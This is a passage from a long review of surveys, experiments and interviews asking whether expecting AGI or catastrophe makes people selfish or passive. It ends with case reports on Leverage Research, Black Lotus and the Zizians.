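In *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that constant talk of doom makes people selfish. He asked why anyone would give up the convenience of fossil fuels if humanity is finished. As evidence, he cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the outlook is so grim that people must focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones.

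*Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia through an online panel. Just over half thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance that our way of life would end within 100 years, and a quarter thought the same of human extinction. Respondents then saw six statements about how to react, and could agree with as many as they liked. The table shows the percentage who agreed, by how likely they thought each disaster was.

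| Statement | Way of life ends: under 50% | Way of life ends: 50% or more | Extinction: under 50% | Extinction: 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on looking after ourselves and those we love | 42 | 52 | 44 | 60 |
| Enjoy life now and don't worry about the world's future | 35 | 33 | 32 | 38 |
| We face a final conflict between good and evil | 27 | 44 | 29 | 58 |
| Return to traditional religious teachings | 31 | 39 | 31 | 47 |
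| Transform our worldview and way of life | 77 | 79 | 78 | 77 |
| Put hope in a growing global movement | 70 | 66 | 69 | 65 |

Pinker correctly reported that 52 per cent of respondents were pessimistic and wanted to look after their own, but he left out that 79 per cent of the same respondents thought we need to transform our way of life to create a better future. Randle and Eckersley did not report how many agreed with both statements, but it must have been at least 31 per cent, because the two figures add up to 131. So at least about three in five of these pessimists also wanted to change the world.

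Pinker summed up the selfish attitude as "Eat, drink, and be merry, for tomorrow we die!" The statement about enjoying life now matches that better than the one he quoted, since looking after one's family in a grim future might mean working overtime and storing food. Only a third of the pessimists agreed with the statement about enjoying life, a slightly smaller share than among everyone else.

The survey does give Pinker some support. People who thought extinction was likely were more inclined to agree with both of the statements about themselves, and were no more enthusiastic about changing the world. They also reported slightly more stress, but the correlation was only 0.15, so fear of extinction accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in stress. The statement about a final conflict between good and evil showed the largest difference. Religion probably explains some of this, since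 people whose church teaches that such a conflict is coming have a reason both to agree with the statement and to expect the end of the world.

*A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* replied that fear can also be a great motivator. The critic had written books on existential risk and said the main reason was fear for humanity's future. That is a single case, and people paralysed by fear would be less likely to write books about it. But agreeing that we should "transform our worldview" is also weak evidence of effort, because agreeing is easy and sounds admirable. Nearly four in five people agreed, whether or not they were frightened.

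### Why short timelines could raise or lower saving

What people do with their money ought to be better evidence than their opinions, and journalists have found AI researchers who stopped saving for retirement. But in economic theory, whether people who expect AGI soon will save less depends on how they think AGI will affect their income and their chances of being alive to spend it.

Suppose a worker earns 100 this decade and would normally earn another 100 in the next. An extra pound is worth less to her the more she is already spending. (In the usual model, her satisfaction in each decade is the logarithm of what she spends. The example leaves out interest and assumes that she can borrow.) Her best plan varies a good deal with what she expects:

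- If she expects nothing unusual, she spends 100 in each decade and saves nothing.
- If she expects AI to triple her pay, she borrows 100 now so that she can spend 200 in each decade.
- If she expects to keep her pay but thinks there is an even chance that AI will kill everyone before the next decade, she borrows 33.
- If she expects to survive but lose her job to AI, with no other income, she saves 50.
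- If she expects to lose her job and also sees an even chance of extinction, she saves 33.

Four of these workers expect AGI at the same time, but two of them borrow and two save. Some models predict even more saving, because they assume that whoever is richest when AGI arrives will own most of the machines that replace workers. Each household then saves to get ahead of the others, but because they all do this, none gets ahead and all spend less until AGI arrives.

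### AI worry and saving in the Boston Fed's survey

In *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations*, a brief for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) used a national panel of about 1,300 heads of household and studied those who had jobs in December 2024 and December 2025. Workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year. Economists would usually expect people who fear for their jobs to save more while they can.

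That figure adjusts for income, age and other characteristics, including whether the person's saving rate had already fallen. But worried workers may still have been short of money, or expected to be soon. Among all workers in 2025, 35 per cent of those who could afford less than the year before expected to save less, compared with 11 per cent of those who could afford the same. Being able to afford less had about twice the effect of worrying about AI.

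The gap in saving expectations between worried and unworried workers also seems to have shrunk. In 2024, worried workers were about 15 percentage points more likely to expect to save less. By 2025 the gap was about 5 points, because the share of unworried workers who expected to save less had risen by about 10 points, while the share of worried workers had hardly changed. These estimates rest on small samples. In December 2025, only about 10 per cent of respondents, or at most 130 people, feared losing their own job to AI.

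The definition of saving also matters. Chapleau and colleagues measured the share of income that people planned to save "rather than invest or spend", so a worker who moves her monthly savings from a bank account into technology shares because she expects AI to make their owners rich would count as saving less. Fear of losing a job to AI is also a much more ordinary worry than belief in the Singularity. A translator could have it without thinking that machines will ever redesign themselves. The survey suggests that AI fears may not make people more prudent, but it provides little evidence about what Singularitarians do with their money.

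### Surveys of transhumanists

Several surveys have asked technologists, including transhumanists, what they expect. In the World Transhumanist Association's 2007 survey of its members, more than nine in ten expected progress to come from human accomplishment. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008) reports that almost a third of respondents also predicted that new technologies would cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Fewer than half thought humans and posthumans would be able to live together in one society.

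Reynolds, a critic of the movement, concluded that a large minority were happy to promote technologies they expected to do great harm. That doesn't follow, because "cataclysmic" can mean violently sudden as well as disastrous, and a member might have expected the change and joined in the hope of making it less harmful. Most members of the best-known transhumanist organisation did not predict such a change by 2040, and Hughes, citing the association's data, wrote that only a minority of transhumanists expected the Singularity by 2050. Researchers who study transhumanists in general are therefore mostly studying people without the belief in question.

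Other surveys from the period relied on self-selected respondents. The futurist Bruce Klein asked online in 2007 when AI would surpass human intelligence, and about half of his 888 respondents gave a date before 2050. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes them only as "friends" of an unspecified kind. *Transhumanists* (Pellissier, 2012) reported on 818 people who filled in a questionnaire during nine days in July 2012. They named curiosity as their main motive, and many wanted to sleep less or not at all. Their answers don't sound resigned, but they don't measure how much the respondents worked.

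*Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, from Hughes's own institute, IEET, reports that 58 per cent of the radical leftists in its survey supported singularitarianism, compared with 45 per cent of everyone else. This does not fit well with Hughes's argument that Singularitarians tend to be libertarians who see politics as pointless. The article suggests that the revolutionary left has long been drawn to the idea of a sudden break with the existing order. People committed to political struggle can evidently like the idea of the Singularity too, but these figures do not show whether it makes them less politically active.

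### Anthropic's staff and Claude's users

The best recent figures on people who build AI come from Anthropic, which polled 1,334 of its staff in August 2026 while the polling company Morning Consult put similar questions to 10,980 American adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91 per cent of the staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of the public. On average, staff thought AI would be able to do 75 per cent of their own work by then, while American workers put the figure at 28 per cent.

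Anthropic staff came close to predicting the feedback loop that Good described. Their median answer was that AI would be able to do 95 per cent of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic 内部调查*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Most expected unemployment in America to pass 12 per cent by 2030, from 4.2 per cent today. Their answers also implied that the economy would be growing by about 17 per cent a year, fast enough to double in under five years.

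TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of both Anthropic staff and the public thought a current AI system could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. Nine in ten staff expected this by 2027, compared with 38 per cent of the public. The two groups disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Staff may have learned something about this from their work that outsiders do not know, or optimists may be more likely to apply to work at Anthropic. Staff also have an interest in the answer, since the company's value depends heavily on what people expect from future AI.

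The staff expected machines to be able to take over most of their work within about four years, yet they were still working at the company, and 95 per cent expected it to employ more people within one year. So a belief in very rapid progress is compatible with working at an AI company. But the survey could not include anyone who had already resigned because of this belief, so it would have missed the clearest cases of withdrawal.

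Another Anthropic survey comes closer to linking expectations with behaviour, because it matched the answers of about 9,700 users of Claude, the company's AI model, to records of how they used it. The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most* reports that people who delegated more work to Claude expected AI to take over a larger share of their work in the coming year, and were more optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding work. Early-career workers were more worried about losing their jobs than experienced workers were, and thought AI could already do more of their work.

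Something similar is true of experts in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that they expected generative AI to assist with 80 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10 per cent. Yet 73 per cent of the experts were positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23 per cent of the public. Expecting rapid change doesn't have to make people gloomy about work, though it may be easier to stay cheerful for people whose careers have benefited from AI.

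### What to ask technologists

None of these results links a technologist's AGI timeline to how much she works or what she has stopped working on. Anthropic's figures cover what its staff expect, but not whether those who expect AGI in two years work longer hours than colleagues who expect it in twenty.

The relevant people to survey are AI safety researchers, effective altruists, members of LessWrong and staff at AI companies. A researcher could ask them when they expect a Singularity, whether they think they can affect the outcome, how many hours they worked last week, and what projects, if any, they have dropped because AI might make them obsolete. Testing whether these groups are cultish needs separate questions about friends, housing and what happens to people who disagree with the group.

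Such a survey would not have to be very large. If weekly hours typically differ from the average by about ten, 400 people with short timelines and 400 with long ones would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of two hours at the usual standard of evidence. Anthropic's staff poll was larger than that. Finding the cause of a difference would be harder, even if researchers questioned the same people again later. An engineer might shorten her timeline in the same month that she gets a better AI model, is promoted or has a baby, any of which could change her hours. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing the timelines of people chosen at random.

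## Randomised experiments

Researchers can't assign people to believe in the Singularity, but they can randomly choose who reads a forecast. Driven and despondent people are then split about evenly between the groups, so any later difference between the groups probably comes from the forecast. This removes the selection effect that weakens the surveys. The drawback is that the forecast is usually a page or less, and most readers are members of the public filling in an online questionnaire.

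### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the items from real news in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Everyone then rated several possible effects of AI, depending on the experiment, for how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years and how much impact they would have.

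The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

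| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
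| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though most are small enough to be chance. The exception is the fall in perceived impact in the second study. The third study, which was larger, did not reproduce this fall, and its result is hard to reconcile with one of more than about 0.2 points. But the two estimates differ by more than would usually happen by chance, and the questionnaire changed between the studies. In the second study, each person rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of risk. In the third, everyone rated all the statements, and the full list of present harms may have reminded people of problems that the headlines had distracted them from. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible.

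Separate ratings can also miss distraction, because a person can give nine out of ten to everything. Hoes and Gilardi had some participants rank AI's effects, which forces a choice, but they judge the distraction claim by the ratings.

Institutions constantly have to make such choices. Suppose voters rate their concern about present harms at 8 and about extinction at 5, and a run of alarming headlines raises their concern about extinction to 6. A parliamentary committee that divides 100 hours of hearings in proportion to these ratings will cut its time on present harms from 62 hours to 57, although nobody has become less worried about them. If the committee instead extends its hearings to 108 hours, it can still spend 62 hours on present harms. An experiment on individual readers can't show which of these will happen. The political cases that Swoboda and colleagues examined are more direct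 evidence, but there were only a few.

Hoes said cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The experiments support that. They are good evidence that reading about extinction does not stop members of the public worrying about bias or lost jobs. But they provide very little evidence about Horgan's engineers, who may worry about cancer as much as ever and still spend their working week on superintelligence.

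### Moving the date

Two political scientists, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, varied the date of the forecast rather than the danger it described. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A fourth group read no forecast. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and rated how much this worried them. They also gave their views on policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

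A nearer date made little difference. The abstract, reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reports that shorter timelines generally increased neither concern about job loss nor support for any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those people were more worried than the control group but did not want different policies. UC Merced's news item *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but also that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly by itself. If nearness were frightening, one would expect the opposite. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 easier to believe.

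The main problem with using this experiment to judge the passivity charge is that the forecasts lacked credibility. They hardly changed people's estimates of when jobs would disappear, so most readers of the 2026 version did not adopt short timelines, and we can't learn much from them about how such a belief affects people. This also makes the result hard to compare with Billet's survey, in which people who already expected the end soon were more willing to support extreme action. Perhaps real conviction has an effect that reading a paragraph does not, or perhaps the people who hold that conviction differ in some other way.

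A repeat of the experiment today might affect people more, because anyone who has watched a current AI agent finish a day's programming has better reason to take a forecast of 2030 seriously than readers had in early 2024. The existing experiment is only indirect evidence about withdrawal. Participants didn't lose interest in paying for retraining, as they might have if a near date made them give up, but nobody measured how much they worked.

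### Giving AI experts something to read

Experts might be expected to take such arguments more seriously. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Each then read one of four texts and rated the statements again:

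- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, on why machines might pursue the wrong goals;
- an excerpt from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies;
- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic scenario for the near future;
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the baseline.

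People were slightly more concerned about catastrophe after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Even the contrast between Aschenbrenner's scenario and the WIRED article made little difference. Field takes this as a sign that experts have firm worldviews and resist changing them.

The experiment was too small to show this, though it may be right. Only 87 people answered the questions after the reading, or about 22 for each text. Comparing the final answers of two groups that size would reliably detect only a difference of at least about one point on the five-point scale. Using the "before" ratings makes the comparison more sensitive, but it could still miss a modest shift. One participant objected that forecasting from rates of improvement was the kind of thinking Kurzweil had used in his books, so at least some experts already knew such arguments and had responses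 to them.

This is the experiment closest to the people Lanier and Horgan criticised, since its participants build or study AI. It measured their opinions a few minutes after a short reading, so it can't show whether they later worked more, worked less or changed projects.

### Promising that science will fix the problem

Becker accuses technologists of leaving climate change for a superintelligence to solve. Researchers have come closest to testing this kind of deferral with experiments on whether faith in scientific progress makes people do less themselves. In *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014), Meijers and Rutjens concluded that it does. An earlier version of the work, in Rutjens's *Start making sense* (2012), describes four experiments with between 41 and 106 participants each, most of them about twenty years old.

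In three of the experiments, people read one of two fake news articles. The optimistic version described science as advancing quickly against cancer, HIV and climate change, with inventions such as electric cars and floating cities. The cautious version also reported progress, but described it as often too slow for urgent problems.

Forty-one students then answered questions about the environment. Those who had read the optimistic article scored 5.15 on a seven-point scale of green attitudes and intentions, compared with 5.95 for the others. On an imaginary shopping trip, they chose an organic product in 2.0 of six categories on average, compared with 3.1 for the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. In another experiment, 84 people imagined managing a polluting factory and decided how often to run its filters, which cost €0.2 million for each extra 10 per cent of the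 time. Those who had read the optimistic article ran the filters 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for those who had read the cautious one.

Meijers and Rutjens explained this by people's need to see the world as orderly. If scientists seem to have things under control, people feel less need to impose order by acting themselves. In support of this, people in a separate experiment (102 participants) were less inclined to think that chance rules their lives if they had read the optimistic article. In another (106 participants), people who unscrambled sentences containing words about disorder gave greener answers than those whose sentences contained words about order. The effect on the factory filters also disappeared among people who had first described a recent event they had fully controlled. The researchers concluded that belief in an outside source of control can make people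 "more passive", and suggested that faith in God or government might do the same.

The idea fits Hughes's account of fatalism well, but the evidence is weak. With 41 people in two groups, a study has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about nine-tenths of a standard deviation. Few short articles have effects that large, so a study of this size that finds one has probably exaggerated it. The study also had no neutral article for comparison. Those who read the optimistic article may have become lazier, or those who read the cautious one may have become more worried and more active. Only the first possibility would support Becker. The shop was also imaginary, so participants spent no money when they chose organic pasta.

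A much larger experiment used real money and found no such effect. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) examines proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Some people fear that these proposals will create a moral hazard, as when a homeowner with fire insurance takes fewer precautions against fire. In 2022 the researchers divided 2,284 Americans, recruited to represent the population, into three groups. One read about reflecting sunlight, another about ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and the third about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to keep them from guessing the study's purpose. Participants earned a little money by answering questions on the texts and could donate it to climate charities.

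Reading about the technology made no significant difference to donations, clicks on climate petitions, support for a carbon tax or plans to reduce emissions. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect big enough to matter, and the results favoured no meaningful effect. Because their comparison group read about cutting emissions, they could separate the effect of promising a fix from the effect of thinking about climate change. Hoes and Gilardi could not separate the two, because their control group saw no headlines.

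I would be wrong to treat this as a refutation of Meijers and Rutjens, because the text was neutral and mentioned the technology's risks.

Reading about a risky way to dim the sun may not reassure people that the problem is in safe hands. Earlier experiments on the subject had conflicting results. In one, Americans who read about such technology became less supportive of cutting emissions, while in another, Germans became more willing to invest in cutting them. Trust in science can also make people want more done. *Enhancing endorsement of scientific inquiry increases support for pro-environment policies* reports an experiment in which a fact sheet about scientific inquiry had this effect. But people can trust scientists' methods, and so believe their warnings, without expecting scientists to solve the problem.

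*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI itself was the promised solution. The 2,142 American participants read either a positive or a negative account of AI's effects on the environment. The positive account made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of government subsidies for technology that uses AI. This partly supports Becker, since people who thought AI would help saw less need for rules. But they also wanted the government to spend more on the solution they had read about, which looks more like redirecting action than postponing it.

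Surveys find a stronger link between optimism and inaction than the larger experiments do. *Techno-optimistic scientists take fewer climate actions* covers 9,199 scientists in 115 countries. Those who thought technology would largely solve the problems caused by climate change were 28 per cent less likely to take part in civic action on it, and 20 per cent less likely to make major changes to how they lived. *Techno-Optimism Reduces Willingness to Address Climate Change*, based on 23,395 people in the Netherlands, estimates that such optimism makes people 18.7 per cent less likely to be willing to give 1 per cent of their household income to address climate change. Both studies are relevant because they examine settled convictions, and the first does so among scientists. But neither assigned the conviction at random, so the reluctance to act may come before the optimism. Someone who doesn't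 want to give up flying, for example, has a motive to believe that engineers will make that sacrifice unnecessary.

Effort is also harder to change than opinion. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested eleven short treatments on 59,440 people in 63 countries. At best, the treatments strengthened beliefs about climate change by 2.3 per cent and support for policies by 2.6 per cent, and one that stirred up negative emotions made people 12.1 per cent more willing to share information. None increased effort on a time-consuming task that planted trees, and several reduced it. Researchers who measure only what people think or post could therefore miss a loss of effort, or take enthusiasm as evidence of work.

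### Learning new skills when machines threaten old ones

People who expect AI to do their jobs might stop learning, or might learn different skills. *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding* (Dolan, 2025) describes nine studies by Monica Gamez-Djokic, Adam Waytz and Maryam Kouchaki, with more than 2,300 participants. Participants read about job competition from automation, job competition from foreign workers, or no particular threat, and then made choices about an imaginary career. Those who had read about automation emphasised their creativity more in job applications. In the last two studies, participants did so even when the researchers described AI as excellent at creative work. In another of the nine studies, science and engineering students close to graduating became more likely to choose creativity training over technical training.

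These students shifted their effort to skills they thought machines would not take over, rather than giving up, as we would expect from the arithmetic of projects that AI might overtake. It is unclear whether they chose well, given what AI can now write and draw. Their choices were also hypothetical, and picking a course from a list takes much less effort than finishing it.

Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation* shows the gap between fear and action more clearly. American workers who were more afraid of losing their jobs to machines were also more likely to plan to retrain, change occupation or join a union. But when Golin and Rauh told workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs, this changed which taxes and benefits the workers wanted but not what they planned to do at work. Some of the link between fear and plans to retrain may therefore come from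 other differences between more and less fearful workers.

In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed 1,736 German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. They asked what share of the work in four tax occupations a computer could already do, then showed randomly chosen advisers the official estimates, which ranged from 57 per cent for auditors to 100 per cent for tax clerks. Advisers who saw all four estimates raised their own by between 9 and 13 percentage points on average. They became more likely to plan training for their staff and expected higher profits, but did not change their plans to hire or dismiss people. Records of job advertisements, which are evidence of what firms did, showed no change either.

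This is mildly reassuring about the charge of withdrawal. Advisers who learned that software could do all of a clerk's core tasks responded by preparing, and did not give up on their clerks. But the estimates covered only what computers could do in 2024. An adviser who expects AI to replace her whole firm in three years might see no point in training anybody.

Responses can also differ between countries. Indeed Hiring Lab reports an experiment in which full-time workers in Japan and the United States read that generative AI would replace either 14 or 47 per cent of jobs. In Japan, each extra percentage point of jobs that workers expected AI to replace within a year made them 4.9 points more likely to intend to use it at work. But reading 47 per cent instead of 14 raised a typical Japanese worker's one-year expectation by only about one point, so it raised the intention to use AI by about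 five points. In the United States, the higher forecast did not increase workers' interest in learning or using AI, perhaps because many more of them already used it.

Two registered trials concern learning more directly. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026) is a study of beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), 1,500 people watch a video about technology replacing workers, one about technology helping them, or an unrelated one. They can then opt in to improving their skills.

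### A trial that would test the passivity charge

All the randomised treatments described here took minutes, and few of the people who received them were technologists. None could produce the conviction of an engineer who has thought about AGI every day for years and whose friends do the same. Larger samples could compensate, but they would be expensive. Suppose people work 0.2 hours less a week for each year earlier they expect AGI. An engineer who moves her date from 2045 to 2030 would then work three hours less a week, a difference well worth knowing about. But an article that makes the average reader expect AGI one year earlier would reduce average weekly hours by only 0.2. If weekly hours typically differ from the average by about ten, researchers would need some 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that reduction.

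A better experiment would use a stronger treatment. Researchers could recruit software engineers and doctoral students who have no firm view about AGI and randomly assign them to one of two eight-week evening courses. One would present the best case that AGI will arrive within a few years, including METR's measurements, and the other the best case that it will take decades, including the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Neither course would require deception, because experts disagree. The courses should have the same teachers and discussion groups of the same size, so that new friends or an inspiring lecturer could not explain the result.

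The trial should also vary whether people think they can affect the outcome, because a short timeline might raise effort among people who see something useful to do and lower it among those who don't. Half the participants in each course could spend the last two evenings on practical ways to make AI go better, while the other half study the history of computing. If a short timeline led the first group to work an hour more each week and the second an hour less, the average would not change, and researchers running a simpler trial would wrongly conclude that timelines have no effect. To detect that pattern, they would need about 1,600 people, provided they also recorded everyone's hours before the course and those hours predicted later ones fairly well (a correlation of 0.7).

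Before paying for a trial of 1,600 people, researchers should pilot the courses on about a hundred and ask them each month when they expect AGI to arrive. The full trial would be a waste if the two groups' estimates don't move several years apart, or if they converge again by the summer.

For at least a year, participants would log how many paid and voluntary hours they spent on AI and on other problems in randomly chosen weeks. They would also list their long-term projects at the start, so that the researchers could later check which projects they had dropped and whether they had dropped them to work on AI. Each participant would get £100 to keep or split among charities. People who have lost heart may stop answering questionnaires, so the researchers should pay well for replies and ask permission at the start to use records such as course completions.

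A trial like this could not settle whether the belief produces cults, because researchers could not ethically put anyone in a group that might take over her life. They could, however, invite a sceptic to half of the discussion groups and see whether the groups without one became more certain or more closed to outsiders.

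## Interviews and case reports from groups accused of being cults

To learn how the alleged cults worked, Ozy Brennan, an animal welfare researcher and science-fiction author, interviewed ten people with ties to troubled groups in or near the rationalist community for an August 2025 article in Asterisk. Brennan also spoke to others who remembered the community's early years.

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups in the community that have held very strange beliefs. Some seem to have done no harm, and Brennan did not name them, to protect people's privacy. The article focuses on Leverage Research, an independent research organisation; Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival; and the Zizians, a loose circle of vegan anarchists linked to six violent deaths.

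### Who talked to Brennan

Brennan is a rationalist and already knew many of the interviewees, who included exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. So people who would probably have refused to talk to a newspaper reporter spoke frankly about the worst years of their lives. But a sample found through friends is likely to miss people who cut all ties with the community after a bad experience, and people who are still loyal to a group that Brennan criticises. Brennan also has a personal reason to blame a few odd groups rather than the wider community, although the article is quite critical of some of the community's favourite ideas.

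The interviewees may have had their own bias about causes. Most of them rejected the view that methods of control do the damage in such groups, and insisted that beliefs were the core problem in theirs. Their view deserves considerable weight because they were there. But rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing everything that follows from a belief and acting on it. Someone with that ideal may find it easier to say that she followed a bad argument than that she was lonely and wanted people to like her.

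### Leverage Research

Leverage's researchers wanted a complete theory of human psychology, and their first attempt, Connection Theory, was supposed to explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. They drew charts of these connections, hoping to resolve the person's problems. They also practised "belief reporting", in which someone firmly intended to tell the truth and then said what she "really" believed. Brennan thinks these techniques could cause mental health problems by themselves, because people tried to live by a model of the mind that was much too simple. For example, a woman briefly annoyed with her partner might report that she did not love him, and then leave him.

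When Connection Theory failed to explain everything, some researchers turned to bodywork and other New Age practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other subconscious signals. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor, but over time many decided the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. Even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around somebody's beliefs about magic. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought one another with occult rituals.

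Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage, described her time there in a 2021 essay that the journalist Max Read quotes in his newsletter. She wrote that her faction held sessions of two to six hours in which members tried to identify and remove a "demon" that had reached them from a rival group. She also wrote that people at Leverage "genuinely thought we were going to take over the US government".

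Leverage had most of the outward features of a high-demand group. Its researchers lived together, which had seemed a sensible way to save money, and mostly dated and socialised with one another. The organisation provided meals and transport and handled their post. When sessions about past trauma brought on a mental health crisis, Leverage looked after the person. This may have been kind, but it meant some researchers had no job, friends, home or therapist outside the group, and some of those who left found themselves helpless.

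Interviewees told Brennan that in Leverage's worst research groups everyone was both a victim and a perpetrator, and that a trainer who broke people down in a six-hour session might be losing sleep to panic attacks from sessions she had undergone herself. Leverage disliked firing people, so it moved those who were suffering, or making others suffer, from one group to another. Each group also kept its research secret from the rest, so the calmer groups could not act as a check on the others, some of which became paranoid about sabotage.

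Other rationalists unintentionally made the isolation worse. Leverage had a bad reputation, so its researchers had to defend their employer whenever someone at a party asked what they did, and they went to fewer parties as a result.

Some of Leverage's research groups stayed basically normal to the end. Interviewees said that groups with a concrete goal, such as the one that developed a cryptocurrency called Reserve, tended to be healthier than those that spent their time on ten-hour sessions of Connection Theory. This is the most useful comparison in the article, because the groups shared an employer, a culture and presumably much the same expectations about AI. Steadier people may have preferred to work on the cryptocurrency, so it isn't a clean test. But it suggests that the staff's shared beliefs about the future cannot by themselves explain why some of them came to fear demons.

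### Black Lotus

Black Lotus was organised around one man, Brent Dill. Its members shared several frameworks meant to help them ignore social convention and take charge of their lives, including one based on the role-playing game *Mage: The Ascension*. Dill supposedly understood the frameworks best, which gave him a great deal of control over the others. Brennan calls him an "alleged rapist", and interviewees described harms that included violations of sexual boundaries and pressure to take drugs.

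One interviewee thought Dill's view of human nature had done more harm than any of that. Dill taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others, and that men act mainly to get sex and women to get resources for their children. If someone outside the group was popular, Dill would point out or invent ways that person exploited others. It took the interviewee a long time to trust people again.

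When a follower complained about Dill, he asked several others what they thought, then sent whoever agreed with him to talk to the person who had complained. This works even if most people disagree with the leader. If each of four followers has a one-in-four chance of taking his side, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent. The person who complained hears from that follower and may conclude that the whole group thinks she is wrong.

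Expecting AGI seems to have played little direct part in any of this, but Dill used an argument that people also make about AGI. He convinced some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. Many rationalists are consequentialists, who judge an action by its results. By that reasoning, if Dill's recovery would do enormous good, no amount of a follower's money, time or emotional energy was too much to spend on it. An enormous imagined catastrophe might lead people to make similar sacrifices to prevent it.

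Some members gained a lot from the group. One had been stuck in a dead-end job for years when Dill put him in charge of building the camp. He worked sixteen-hour days, led about a dozen people and discovered that he was good at it. Another still treasures his time there and said the group was fine when Dill was away. His account is better evidence for blaming the leader than anything Brennan found at Leverage.

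### What the Zizians believed

Outsiders named the Zizians after Ziz LaSota, a computer engineer who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 to work on AI safety. According to Read, LaSota became well known around Yudkowsky's institute and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on clear thinking. By 2019 someone senior at CFAR had told her that she was probably "net negative", meaning that her work on AI would do more harm than good. That would be especially painful to hear for someone who thinks AI will decide the fate of every living thing.

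That November, LaSota and three others put on Guy Fawkes masks and blocked the entrance to a CFAR reunion. Police arrested them, and rationalists set up a website to warn people about LaSota.

By then she had developed her own philosophy on her blog. She believed that any creature that might be sentient has the same rights as a human, so she considered meat-eating a holocaust. She also thought that the two halves of the brain were separate people, that most people were evil or at best neutral, and that both halves were good in only about one person in 400. She and her friends experimented with putting one half of the brain to sleep at a time. According to Read, two of her associates had died by suicide by the end of 2021.

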